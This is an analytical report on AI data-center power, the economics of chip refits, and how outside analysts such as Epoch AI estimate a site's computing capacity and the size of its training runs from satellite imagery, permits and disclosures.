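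2 × yearly value of a unit > $5.20

A unit has to be worth more than $2.60 a year. Refit work raises this threshold, while selling the old servers lowers it:

yearly value of a unit × (new units per watt − old units per watt) > (servers + refit work − resale) ÷ years of use

If refit work cost $6 per watt, half of what Epoch AI estimates for new land, buildings and utility works, the threshold would rise from $2.60 to $3.20. If the old servers also sold for $6.50 per watt, a quarter of the new ones' price, the threshold would fall to $2.55. Both amounts are illustrative. The resale price is harder to predict, because old servers would be hard to sell if every site were short of power.

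A developer with spare power can keep both generations running. New chips then add three units per watt, instead of the two they add when they replace old chips. They cost $5.20 plus about $0.60 for electricity, so they pay off if a unit is worth more than $1.93 a year. The old chips are worth running as long as a unit is worth more than the $0.60 or so it costs to power them. If a unit is worth $2.25, a developer should buy new chips to fill empty space but not to replace the old ones at a full site.

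How much a unit is worth depends partly on how scarce power is. The simple calculation above leaves out financing, which raises the yearly cost of servers to about $6.20 per watt. At a new site, the full yearly cost, including the building and electricity, is about $8.50 per watt. If power were easy to get, competing developers would keep building until a watt of the newest chips earned roughly that much a year. Each of its three units would then be worth $2.83, and the two units gained by replacing old chips would bring in $5.67 a year, less than the $6.20 that replacement costs. If power were scarce enough for that watt to earn $17, the two units would bring in $11.33, well above the cost of replacement.

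More generally, let *m* be the earnings of a watt of the newest chips divided by their full cost, and let *r* be their computation per watt divided by that of the old chips. Replacement pays when:

$8.50 × m × (1 − 1/r) > $6.20

| Earnings of a watt of the newest chips | Improvement needed before replacement pays | Time this takes at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its full cost | 3.7 times | 3.9 years |
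| 1.5 times its full cost | 1.9 times | 2.0 years |
| 2 times its full cost | 1.6 times | 1.3 years |

(Before refit work, downtime and resale.)

Power scarcity can therefore cut the useful life of a chip from about four years to less than two. These times are probably too short, because the formula assumes that a unit of computation keeps its value over the new chips' life, although its price will likely fall, and leaves out the benefit of waiting another year for better chips. A developer who refits every 16 months would also have part of the site closed for much of that time.

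### Old chips are still at work

Based on the rental price of an H100, a watt of chips appears to earn about twice what it costs. If so, operators should already be replacing H100s with Rubin. But public records seem to show few refits of AI halls in 2025 and 2026 where the chips before and after are known. Even Colossus 1, which changed its cooling, kept its old chips. Some refits may have gone unnoticed, since an operator can replace chips indoors without a new permit or any change that a satellite would detect.

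Company reports about old chips also suggest that they have long lives. CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that prices for older chips were at or above their levels from years ago. He had earlier said that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, the chips were immediately contracted again at 95% of the original price. CoreWeave and Nvidia both gain if investors believe that chips last. The investor Michael Burry disagrees, and accuses the big cloud companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by assuming that their chips will last five or six years.

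If computation is valuable, the extra computation from a refit is valuable too, so high rents for old chips aren't by themselves a reason to keep them. The rents suggest that something other than weak demand keeps the old chips in place.

New chips may be in short supply. A developer who can get only a limited number will put them in a new building first, where they add three units per watt, and will refit old halls only when the new space runs out. That may not happen often as long as companies keep finding more power. Old halls may also be unsuitable for newer chips. Tom's Hardware attributes the profits from old GPUs to both power constraints and legacy infrastructure, which makes sense if the newest racks can't use the power in an air-cooled hall with weak floors. Contracts can also delay replacement. For example, CoreWeave has promised A100s to a customer until 2029 and can't remove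 them before then.

Many AI halls are also still new. If power were only mildly scarce, chips installed in 2024 would be due for replacement around 2027 or 2028, so the next two years should test the argument better than the last two. Some in the industry are preparing for these replacements. Linda Li of Re-Teck, which recovers and resells used equipment, argues that operators should plan for their hardware's next use before installing it (Vincent, 2026, *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*).

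### From Jaguar to Titan

A much better documented refit took place in 2012, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee turned its supercomputer Jaguar into a new machine called Titan. Jaguar had started in 2005 with 56 cabinets and a peak of 25 trillion operations per second. After half a dozen upgrades it had 200 cabinets and was 92 times as fast, at 2,300 trillion operations per second (2.3 petaflops), according to *Jaguar Gone But Not Forgotten* (2012) by OLCF, the part of the laboratory that runs its largest computers. Those upgrades combined better chips with more cabinets, but the change to Titan kept the count at 200.

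The laboratory did the work in two phases. By February 2012, it had replaced all 18,688 of Jaguar's processor boards, along with the memory and the network between them. This raised the peak from 2.3 to 3.3 petaflops, according to OLCF's *Moving to Titan*. It also put GPUs on 960 of the boards, which ORNL had announced would let scientists start adapting their programs. That autumn, it began removing these trial GPUs and adding 18,688 newer ones, which took the peak above 20 petaflops.

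| | Jaguar before the upgrade | Titan |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinets | 200 | 200 |
| Peak speed | 2.3 petaflops | over 20 petaflops |
| Power | 6.95 MW | "essentially the same", or 10–11 MW |
| Peak operations per second per watt | 335 million | 1.8 to 2.9 billion |

OLCF's *Titan Cray XK7* describes Titan as about ten times as powerful as Jaguar in the same space, "drawing essentially the same level of power", but doesn't give megawatts. The Register (2012) reports 6.95 MW for Jaguar's computing equipment, and Data Center Knowledge gives an expected 10 to 11 MW for Titan. These figures may not cover the same equipment. If they do, power rose by 44% to 58%, and computation per watt rose five- or sixfold, instead of the almost ninefold gain at equal power. Either way, most of the added speed came from more computation per watt.

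Route Fifty's *Supercomputing takes new direction at Oak Ridge* (2012) cites an Oak Ridge official who explained that GPUs speed up a computer within the same footprint and power envelope. The Register estimated that reaching 20 petaflops with ordinary processors alone would have taken about 30 MW and more than 800 cabinets.

The refit was easier than most AI refits would be. Cray built both machines, the new boards went into the same 200-cabinet space, and the existing cooling system could handle the new heat. The gain was also unusually large because Oak Ridge moved most of the arithmetic from ordinary processors to GPUs, a change that AI developers have already made. Scientists had to rewrite programs to benefit from the GPUs, so useful output probably rose more slowly than peak speed.

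### Record sites are growing too

Titan stayed in its old cabinets, but the largest AI sites keep getting bigger. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3-fold a year), and the record for IT power has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year). Capacity is power multiplied by computation per watt. Over ten months, capacity doubles 10/7 times and power doubles once, so power accounts for 70% of the growth in capacity on a logarithmic scale, and more efficient chips account for the other 30%.

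An older Epoch AI dataset gives nearly the same split. The performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their power every 13, which makes power's share of the growth 69%. Frontier developers have therefore obtained most of their extra computation by using more electricity, rather than by improving the chips at sites with constant power.

The split is approximate. The power trend rests on only six records, three of them from New Carlisle. When Epoch AI varied the dates and power estimates within their likely errors, yearly growth ranged from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold. Most capacity estimates also start from power and an assumed chip, so the gap between the two trends partly reflects Epoch AI's assumptions about efficiency.

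The two records often belong to different sites. In October 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta took the capacity record with about 370,000 H100e on 321 MW. New Carlisle had more power, 398 MW, but only 300,000 H100e. In the November 2026 ranking by Epoch AI, New Carlisle leads in IT power with 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946, although Colossus 2 has more computing capacity. (Another page by Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 first in power as well, at 1,246 MW.)

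Chips may contribute more in the next two years. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have about 3.7 million H100e on 1,676 MW in January 2028. That is 3.4 times the capacity of Colossus 2 in mid-2026 on 1.8 times the power, so power would account for slightly under half of the increase. The three sites that Epoch AI expects to set power records in 2028 have only about half as much power as the past trend predicts. Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence of a slowdown, because the projections are few and construction plans change.

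## Estimating a site's computation from its size and power

Epoch AI mostly estimates its figures for New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and other large sites from outside. Satellite photographs show the cooling equipment but not the chips, so Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling, then its chips from its power. The power estimate is fairly accurate, but the chip estimate can be off by a factor of two even when the power figure is right. An owner who refits a full site can increase that error without changing the site's power.

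### From a photograph to megawatts

Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. It finds others by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus project in an Ohio business park, its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. They knew only the county of one Amazon project in Mississippi, so they searched for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to those at Amazon's Indiana site. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

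From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, except for its combination of outdoor cooling units, a row of backup generators and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less for identifying these features, and notes that the small fans on air-cooled chillers are usually distinct only when pixels are smaller than 30 centimeters. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are much coarser but frequent enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roof.

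The next step is to count the cooling units and measure them. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

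The estimate includes a cooling overhead because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The peak PUE is normally one of Epoch AI's default values, 1.2 or 1.4.

Counting chillers gave a good estimate of the power and chip count at Colossus 2 in Memphis. SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers there on August 22, 2025, and put their capacity at roughly 200 MW, or about 1.7 MW each, enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers two weeks later and also estimated 200 MW. SpaceX, which now owns the site, later disclosed in its S-1, the filing a company makes before going public, that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers alone and adds 14% for networks and other equipment, which makes 239 MW of IT power. The 200 MW estimate from the chillers was about 84%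 of that.

### From megawatts to chips

If a company discloses the type and number of its chips, Epoch AI only has to multiply the number by each chip's peak speed. Most companies don't. Epoch AI then infers the type from the chips' owner and the building's opening date, assuming that chips start work about three months after their sale. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200, the chip in GB200 systems. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, the TPU v6e and v7. The rest is arithmetic:

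number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

H100e = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The factor of 1.74 is the ratio of IT power to chip power in Nvidia's GB200 system. Epoch AI also uses it for other companies' servers, where it may be less accurate.

One building at Stargate Abilene has 103 MW of IT power. A GB200 chip draws up to 1.2 kW, so the building can power 103,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1.74), or about 49,300 chips. Each chip equals about 2.5 H100e, for a total of 125,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 127,000, based on about 50,000 chips.

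Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia takes more guesswork. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment and estimated their IT power at 286 MW. But the racks may not all be full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* adjusts for this with a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the whole Horinger New Area, which lowers the estimate to 216 MW. Three of the buildings, with 170 MW, were running by November 2026. Epoch AI inferred this from the colored ghost images that moving fans leave in satellite photos and from condensed water vapor above some of the cooling towers. These signs don't show how many racks were running in each building.

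Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month lag, to work out which chips were probably on sale when each building opened. They arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth about 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

### How accurate the power estimate is

Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model's estimates were almost exactly right in both. At Google's Omaha site, one of the two, Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW from seven towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 212 MW. The match confirms the towers' rated capacity, but not how much heat the computers produce. Epoch AI puts each Omaha building at only 79 MW of IT power, so the towers may have a lot of spare capacity or serve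 more than one building.

Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these same cases, so errors at new sites could be larger. It also estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 MW, the true value is therefore probably between 71 and 140 MW. In principle the error could be larger, because a cooling unit's capacity can range from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the owner runs it, but Epoch AI has not seen errors of that size in practice.

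Combining several kinds of evidence helps in estimating a site's power. Epoch AI's six estimates of facility power per building at Abilene, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chips, ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that six of the eight buildings came to 618 MW, or 103 MW each. This matches the IT power per building that the developer Crusoe had reported earlier. Compared with Epoch AI's 147 MW, it implies a peak PUE of about 1.4.

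The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Air-cooled condensers need a different model.

Some sites have almost no visible cooling equipment to count. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Amazon's standard buildings cool the servers directly with outside air. For Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, Epoch AI relies on permits, construction progress and Amazon's statements. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which fits Epoch AI's estimate for the seven buildings then in use.

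### The same power, half the computation

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because it is hard to determine the type, number or power consumption of chips from them. The Federation of American Scientists describes their view as conservative and thinks images can support broad estimates of capacity. The Federation's writer had worked on Epoch AI's database, so this isn't a fully independent opinion. The results so far suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating power but right about the difficulty of identifying and counting chips.

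Huawei's site at Wuhu in eastern China is a good example. According to *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's log of changes to its database, Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at 97,000 H100e on November 1, 2026, and cut the estimate by 45%, to 53,000, five days later. Its estimate of the site's IT power fell by only 1%, from 199 to 197 MW.

The two estimates differed because they assumed different chips. Epoch AI had assumed 100,700 Ascend 910Cs. It reduced this to 22,800 and added 33,300 of the older 910B, 33,100 of the newer 950PR and 83,600 of Nvidia's much less efficient H20s. In the new estimate, nearly half the chips come from Nvidia, Huawei's main foreign competitor, and an analyst who knew only that Huawei owned the site would have had little reason to expect this.

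There are other cases like Wuhu. Lake Mariner is a former coal plant in New York State where Anthropic probably uses Google's TPU v7 chips. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* projected 396,000 H100e for one new building and 520,000 for the next, each with 168 MW. A month later, Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* projected 234,000 for each of the two buildings, still at 168 MW. The July figures are about 2,400 and 3,100 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,400 for the first building with TPUs, so Epoch AI had probably assumed that later buildings would get much better chips. In October, Epoch AI lowered its projection for a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e after replacing some of the Rubin chips in its estimate with older B300s, the chips in GB300 systems.

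### Computation per megawatt at six sites

Chips differ so much in computation per watt that power is a poor guide to which of two sites does more computation. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of capacity divided by its estimates of IT power.

| Site | Chips | Estimate as of | IT power | Capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Wuhu | H20, Ascend 910B, 910C and 950PR | Nov. 6, 2026 | 197 MW | 53,000 H100e | 269 |
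| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C and 910B | Nov. 6, 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 476 |
| New Carlisle | Trainium2 | Oct. 19, 2026 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 789 |
| Colossus 2 | B200 and B300 | Nov. 30, 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,184 |
| Stargate Abilene | B200 and B300 | Nov. 1, 2026 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,237 |
| Lake Mariner | TPU v7 | Oct. 31, 2026 | 210 MW | 293,000 H100e | 1,395 |

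New Carlisle has 26% more power than Abilene but 20% less computing capacity. Lake Mariner has slightly more power than Horinger but 3.6 times the computing capacity. Computing capacity per megawatt differs by a factor of five between Wuhu and Lake Mariner.

The ratios are estimates, and the last column mainly reflects which chip Epoch AI assumes each site uses. The evidence for that assumption is strong at New Carlisle, where Amazon confirmed the Trainium2, and at Colossus 2, where SpaceX named its chips, but weaker at Horinger. New Carlisle's first 16 buildings come to 754 H100e per megawatt, while the two that Epoch AI added in October come to about 1,040. Epoch AI projects the same rate for later buildings with the newer Trainium3, so it may have assumed Trainium3 for these two as well, although the site's page names only Trainium2 as the chip now in use.

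Epoch AI recently revised several of these figures. On November 6, it lowered its figures for Horinger from 89,000 H100e and 184 MW. At the end of the month, its figures for New Carlisle and Abilene were unchanged, but it had raised those for Colossus 2 from the 1.112 million H100e and 946 MW it gave only days before. Computation per megawatt at Colossus 2 stayed almost the same, as one would expect if the owner added more of the same chips.

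A building's opening date can affect an estimate of a site's computation as much as its chips do. Epoch AI's database shows Lake Mariner's capacity rising from 59,000 to 293,000 H100e on October 31 because Epoch AI expected a second building to start operating around then. That expectation rested on a February statement by the site's developer, TeraWulf, and a July photograph of workers still installing generators. If the building opened late, the October figure was five times too high. Epoch AI undercounted the buildings at Abilene, where Oracle announced on September 10 that it had delivered six, but the database listed only four until October 28.

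Construction forecasts also tend to be too early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) expected New Carlisle to pass 1 GW of facility power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Based on Epoch AI's later figures and default peak PUE values, they did so by March, June and November respectively. Delays of two to four months are short for construction but significant when the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months.

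### Why floor space is a poorer guide

Area is the easiest thing to measure from above, and Epoch AI has measured it at three sites. The table compares these measurements with IT power.

| Site | Main buildings | Whole site | IT power | MW per km² of building | MW per km² of site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 0.073 km² | 0.39 km² | 340 MW | 4,700 | 870 |
| Stargate Abilene | 0.36 km² | 3.5 km² | 824 MW | 2,300 | 235 |
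| Meta Hyperion (projected for 2028) | not known | 11 km² | 1,632 MW | – | 150 |

An analyst who scaled up from Colossus 1 by building area would overestimate Abilene's power by a factor of two. Scaling by site area would overestimate it by a factor of almost four, because the computer buildings cover only about 10% of the land at Abilene. The rest is for power equipment, cooling, roads and open ground. Abilene's racks are denser than most of those at Colossus 1, so its lower power per square kilometer must come from how its developers laid out the buildings.

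Horinger is an even clearer case, because its three zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings. In the August 2026 images, the buildings in the southern zone had many cooling towers and chillers on their roofs. In the northern zone, one building had three towers and several small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling. Cottier and Bye left the northern zone out of their estimate because its buildings are unlikely to house powerful AI chips, whereas an estimate based on area would have counted both zones alike.

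Rising rack density will make the problem worse. The Uptime Institute (2025) expects racks of 1 MW before the end of the decade. Racks on the same floor area could then draw a hundred times as much power as ordinary 10 kW racks do, if the owner could supply that power and remove the heat.

Area is still useful as a rough check. At Fairwater, 1.5 GW looked wrong given the size of the building. But even this check will get weaker, because a number that is absurd for today's racks may be plausible for those of 2030.

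### Upper and lower bounds

A power estimate is most useful for estimating the maximum computation a site could do. A site with 100 MW of IT power can run 72,000 H100e if its chips are as power-efficient as the H100 systems in Colossus 1. After a refit with Rubin chips, it can run about 245,000 on the same power. An analyst who infers the chips from the building's opening date would miss the refit and still estimate 72,000.

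This error grows as chips improve, so an upper bound has to assume the best chips on sale now, even for an old building:

upper bound = highest plausible IT power × compute per watt of the best chips the owner could have

lower bound = lowest plausible IT power × share of it that AI chips use × compute per watt of the worst chips likely to be there

The next table applies this to a site for which Epoch AI's cooling model estimates 100 MW of IT power. It uses the factor of 1.4 for the error in power, Rubin as the best chip, and the mix of chips at Wuhu as the worst.

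| What the analyst knows | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Only the estimated power | 0 | 343,000 H100e |
| AI chips of an unknown type fill the site | 19,000 H100e | 343,000 H100e |
| The chips are B200s or B300s | 88,000 H100e | 173,000 H100e |
| The site has 48,000 B200s | 121,000 H100e | 121,000 H100e |

(The ranges for power hold about 80% of the time, so these are not absolute limits.)

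In the second row, the upper bound is 18 times the lower bound. Uncertainty about power contributes a factor of two and uncertainty about chips a factor of nine, so a reliable list of chips would narrow the range much more than better satellite images would.

The lower bound in the first row is zero because a site can use a lot of power without any AI chips. On September 30, 2025, Lake Mariner had 245 MW of capacity for mining Bitcoin and 22.5 MW for AI and similar computing. Applying Epoch AI's formulas to the whole site's power would have overestimated its AI capacity about twelvefold.

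The upper bound also has weaknesses. With the power caps in Nvidia's MaxLPS design, an owner could install about 60% more Rubin chips than the bound assumes, but could not run them all at full speed at once.

The owner may also be unable to get the best chips. With Rubin chips, Horinger's 170 MW could support about 417,000 H100e, five times the current estimate, but export controls make this unlikely. Huawei's next generation of chips might not raise the number at all. Epoch AI projects that a new building at Horinger, due in 2028 with Ascend 950DT chips, will add 37,000 H100e on 135 MW. That is only 274 H100e per megawatt, well below the rate of the older chips already there. Newer chips may be better in other ways, but an analyst can't assume that every refit raises 8-bit capacity.

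A meter reading of average consumption must be converted to capacity before it can go into either formula. Sites in Epoch AI's database typically consume 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. An average of 70 MW could therefore come from a fully equipped 100 MW site, so an upper bound based on 70 MW would be too low.

### Records that narrow the range

**Chip sales** limit the total number of chips across an owner's sites. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI's estimates, and Cottier and Bye's figure for Horinger would account for 11% of them. That is plausible for one of China's largest AI sites. If the estimate had required most of the supply, it would almost certainly have been wrong. Sales data also help after a refit, since a company that has bought few new chips can't have put them in every old building. But the data don't show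 which buildings the chips went to, and they aren't always independent of the site estimates. Epoch AI's estimate of xAI's chips comes from its analysis of xAI's sites, so using it to check those sites would be circular. Epoch AI says it avoids this by relying only on the independent parts of its sales data.

Company disclosures narrow the range most, especially in documents where a false statement has legal consequences. SpaceX's filing lists a second cluster at Colossus 2 with 110,000 GB300 chips and a planned expansion with at least 220,000 more. With the first cluster included, all three come to about 830 MW for the servers, or 946 MW of IT power. In June 2026 the cooling equipment pointed to about 850 MW and the gas turbines to about 900 MW, so Epoch AI was confident that the expansion had taken place.

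Less formal statements need more care. "50,000 GB200s" could refer to 50,000 chips or to 50,000 modules with two chips each. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean single chips, but an analyst who guessed wrong would be off by a factor of two. Announcements can also describe things that have not happened yet. The Federation of American Scientists compared company statements with images of Colossus 1 and of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies.

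Epoch AI labels the type and number of chips in each record of its database as either disclosed by a company or estimated from the formulas. It names a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites and a user for 71, and notes how confident it is in each.

**Permits** mostly improve the estimates of power and dates. An air-quality permit lists the backup generators and their capacity, which owners often match to the site's peak power. But at the largest AI sites, the generators increasingly cover much less than the peak. Applications sometimes include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. A Texas construction filing helped Epoch AI date the opening of Abilene's second building to December 2025. None of these documents identify the chips, and owners can change their plans after filing.

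Changes in cooling equipment sometimes indicate which chips a site uses. Abilene's later buildings have the same design as the first two but slightly larger chillers. Epoch AI concluded that they hold the same number of servers, each drawing a little more power, which fits the B300. Sales of the B300 were also rising at the time. Confusing the B200 with the B300 would hardly affect the estimate in H100e, because the two chips have the same 8-bit speed.

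A refit is easiest to spot when an air-cooled hall changes to liquid cooling, because the owner may have to replace outdoor equipment, as xAI did at Colossus 1. If the hall already has liquid cooling and the new racks give off the same total heat, the chillers and cooling towers can stay as they are. An outsider would then have to learn about the new chips from sales records or the company.

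## From a site's capacity to the size of a training run

A site's computing capacity is the most it could do. The size of a single training run also depends on how much of the site the developer gave it, how well it used the chips and how long it lasted:

training compute = computing capacity × share of the site used × utilization × duration

Stargate Abilene shows how much these last three factors matter. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1,019,000 H100e, or about 2.0 × 10²¹ operations per second at 8 bits, on 824 MW of IT power. Suppose a run gets a tenth of the site for 60 days (5.2 million seconds) at 40% utilization:

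2.0 × 10²¹ × 0.1 × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

With the whole site for 180 days, the same formula gives 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, thirty times as much.

| Share of the site | Duration | Utilization | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 days | 40% | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10% | 180 days | 40% | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 50% | 90 days | 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 100% | 180 days | 10% | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
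| 100% | 180 days | 40% | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The site has the same chips and power capacity in every row. All the figures are for 8-bit arithmetic, and a run using 16-bit arithmetic would do half as many operations at the same utilization.

### How much of its computation a developer spends on one run

AI companies use much of their computation to serve users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computation about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D) in 2025, and that R&D's share was larger in 2024. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* uses a lower figure for serving, 40%. Leaked accounts in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* show that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D that year and $6.05 billion under "cost of revenue". If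 both sums paid only for computation, serving took 36%, but Microsoft was just one of OpenAI's suppliers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's split in 2025 was similar, with about $4.1 billion spent on computation for R&D and $2.7 billion (40% of the total) on serving.

Most R&D computation goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. For the two Chinese companies, they took total spending from stock market filings and calculated the cost of the final runs from each model's estimated training compute. The margins of error are wide. MiniMax's Hailuo 02 could have cost between $5 million and $51 million, and without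 the Hailuo models MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

Measurements from a much smaller developer give a similar result. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the chip time behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 and 32 billion weights. Of 8.34 million GPU-hours, 82% went to development, including failed runs and tests of different settings. In earlier models the share was about half. Morrison and colleagues explain that training now has more stages and each one needs its own experiments, which would apply to larger developers too.

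If final runs take about 10% of R&D computation and R&D takes half of the total, final runs take about 5% of the total computation of a company like OpenAI. That 5% is an average over a whole year and all of OpenAI's sites, so it shouldn't be applied to Abilene alone. If the company did all its final training in three months, the share during those months would be 20%. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e, and 20% of that is roughly 350,000, more than the 255,000 at Abilene. A developer can therefore spend a small part of its computation on final runs and still fill an entire site with one of them. Epoch AI expects Abilene to host OpenAI's largest cluster, which makes it more likely that a final run would use a large share of the site.

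Spending also gives a rough idea of which part of the thirtyfold range is realistic. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs in 2024. At $2 per GPU-hour and 25% of an H100's 16-bit peak, that buys about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, half of the lowest figure in the table. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026. If final runs get the same share as in 2024, they will get $2.5 billion, enough for 1 × 10²⁷ operations at the old prices and perhaps twice that at current ones. That total covers a year of final runs, which suggests that the largest is well below 10²⁸, but the share could easily have changed in two years.

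### Several tenants

Epoch AI also warns that companies can divide a data center among several users or run many jobs there at once. Abilene has only one known user, but SpaceX now rents out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Developers also rent from several owners. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026.

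A training site can switch to serving users when its tenant changes, even if its chips stay the same. An observer who knows a site's power and owner may therefore not know whose training run to look for, or whether there is one.

### How long a run lasts

There is less evidence on how long training runs last than on spending. Newkirk and colleagues say only that large runs can take months of continuous operation, and developers seldom publish start and end dates.

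A simple argument suggests an upper limit. Suppose a developer wants a new model by a certain date, and a run can use only the capacity that exists when it starts. Starting earlier gives the run more time but less capacity. If capacity grows at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *L* does an amount of work proportional to

*L* × e^(−*gL*)

which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. The record for capacity at one site grows 3.3-fold a year, so *g* is 1.19 and the best length is ten months. If better methods also halve the operations needed for a given result each year (an illustrative rate), it falls to a little over six months. So 180 days looks like a reasonable upper figure for a developer whose capacity is growing quickly.

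Scarce power changes this result because capacity at a site with constant power grows only as fast as chips improve. If chips improve 40% a year, with the same gain from better methods, the best length for a run is almost a year. A developer who can't get more power therefore has less reason to wait and more reason to let a run continue. The argument ignores competitors, who give developers a reason to finish sooner, and it doesn't apply to a run that adds chips after it starts.

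Growth during a run also affects the Abilene figures. According to Epoch AI, the site had 509,000 H100e from late May 2026, 764,000 from September 10 and 1,019,000 from November 1. In the 180 days to December 5, the whole site could therefore have done about 8 × 10²⁷ operations at 40% utilization, a third less than the highest figure in the table. A run that uses all eight buildings for 180 days can't finish before the end of April 2027.

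### How well a run uses the chips

*Pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text, usually takes up most of a run. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15% to 35% in pretraining for the two Chinese companies. Those companies train on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, so a large American site could do better. Meta reached 41% with 16,000 H100s. The 40% in the Abilene example is realistic for good pretraining but too high as a default. At 15%, a tenth of the site running for 60 days performs only 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the range widens from thirtyfold to eightyfold.

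Utilization is much lower in *reinforcement learning* (RL), a later stage in which the model generates answers, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The chips spend much of this stage generating text one token at a time and have to wait for memory, as they do when serving users. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% for RL in their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix, so even specialists don't seem to have settled on a number. At 5% utilization, RL does an eighth as many operations as pretraining does at 40% utilization on the same chips in the same time.

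If a developer replaces a month of pretraining with a month of RL, the run's training compute falls, though the change may well improve the model.

### Runs across several sites

The highest figure for Abilene limits what that site can contribute to a run, but the run itself can be larger because a developer can connect several sites. Oracle and OpenAI have another site under construction about 20 km away. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that it will have 3.6 million H100e on 1,400 MW. A run that used both sites could have more than four times Abilene's capacity.

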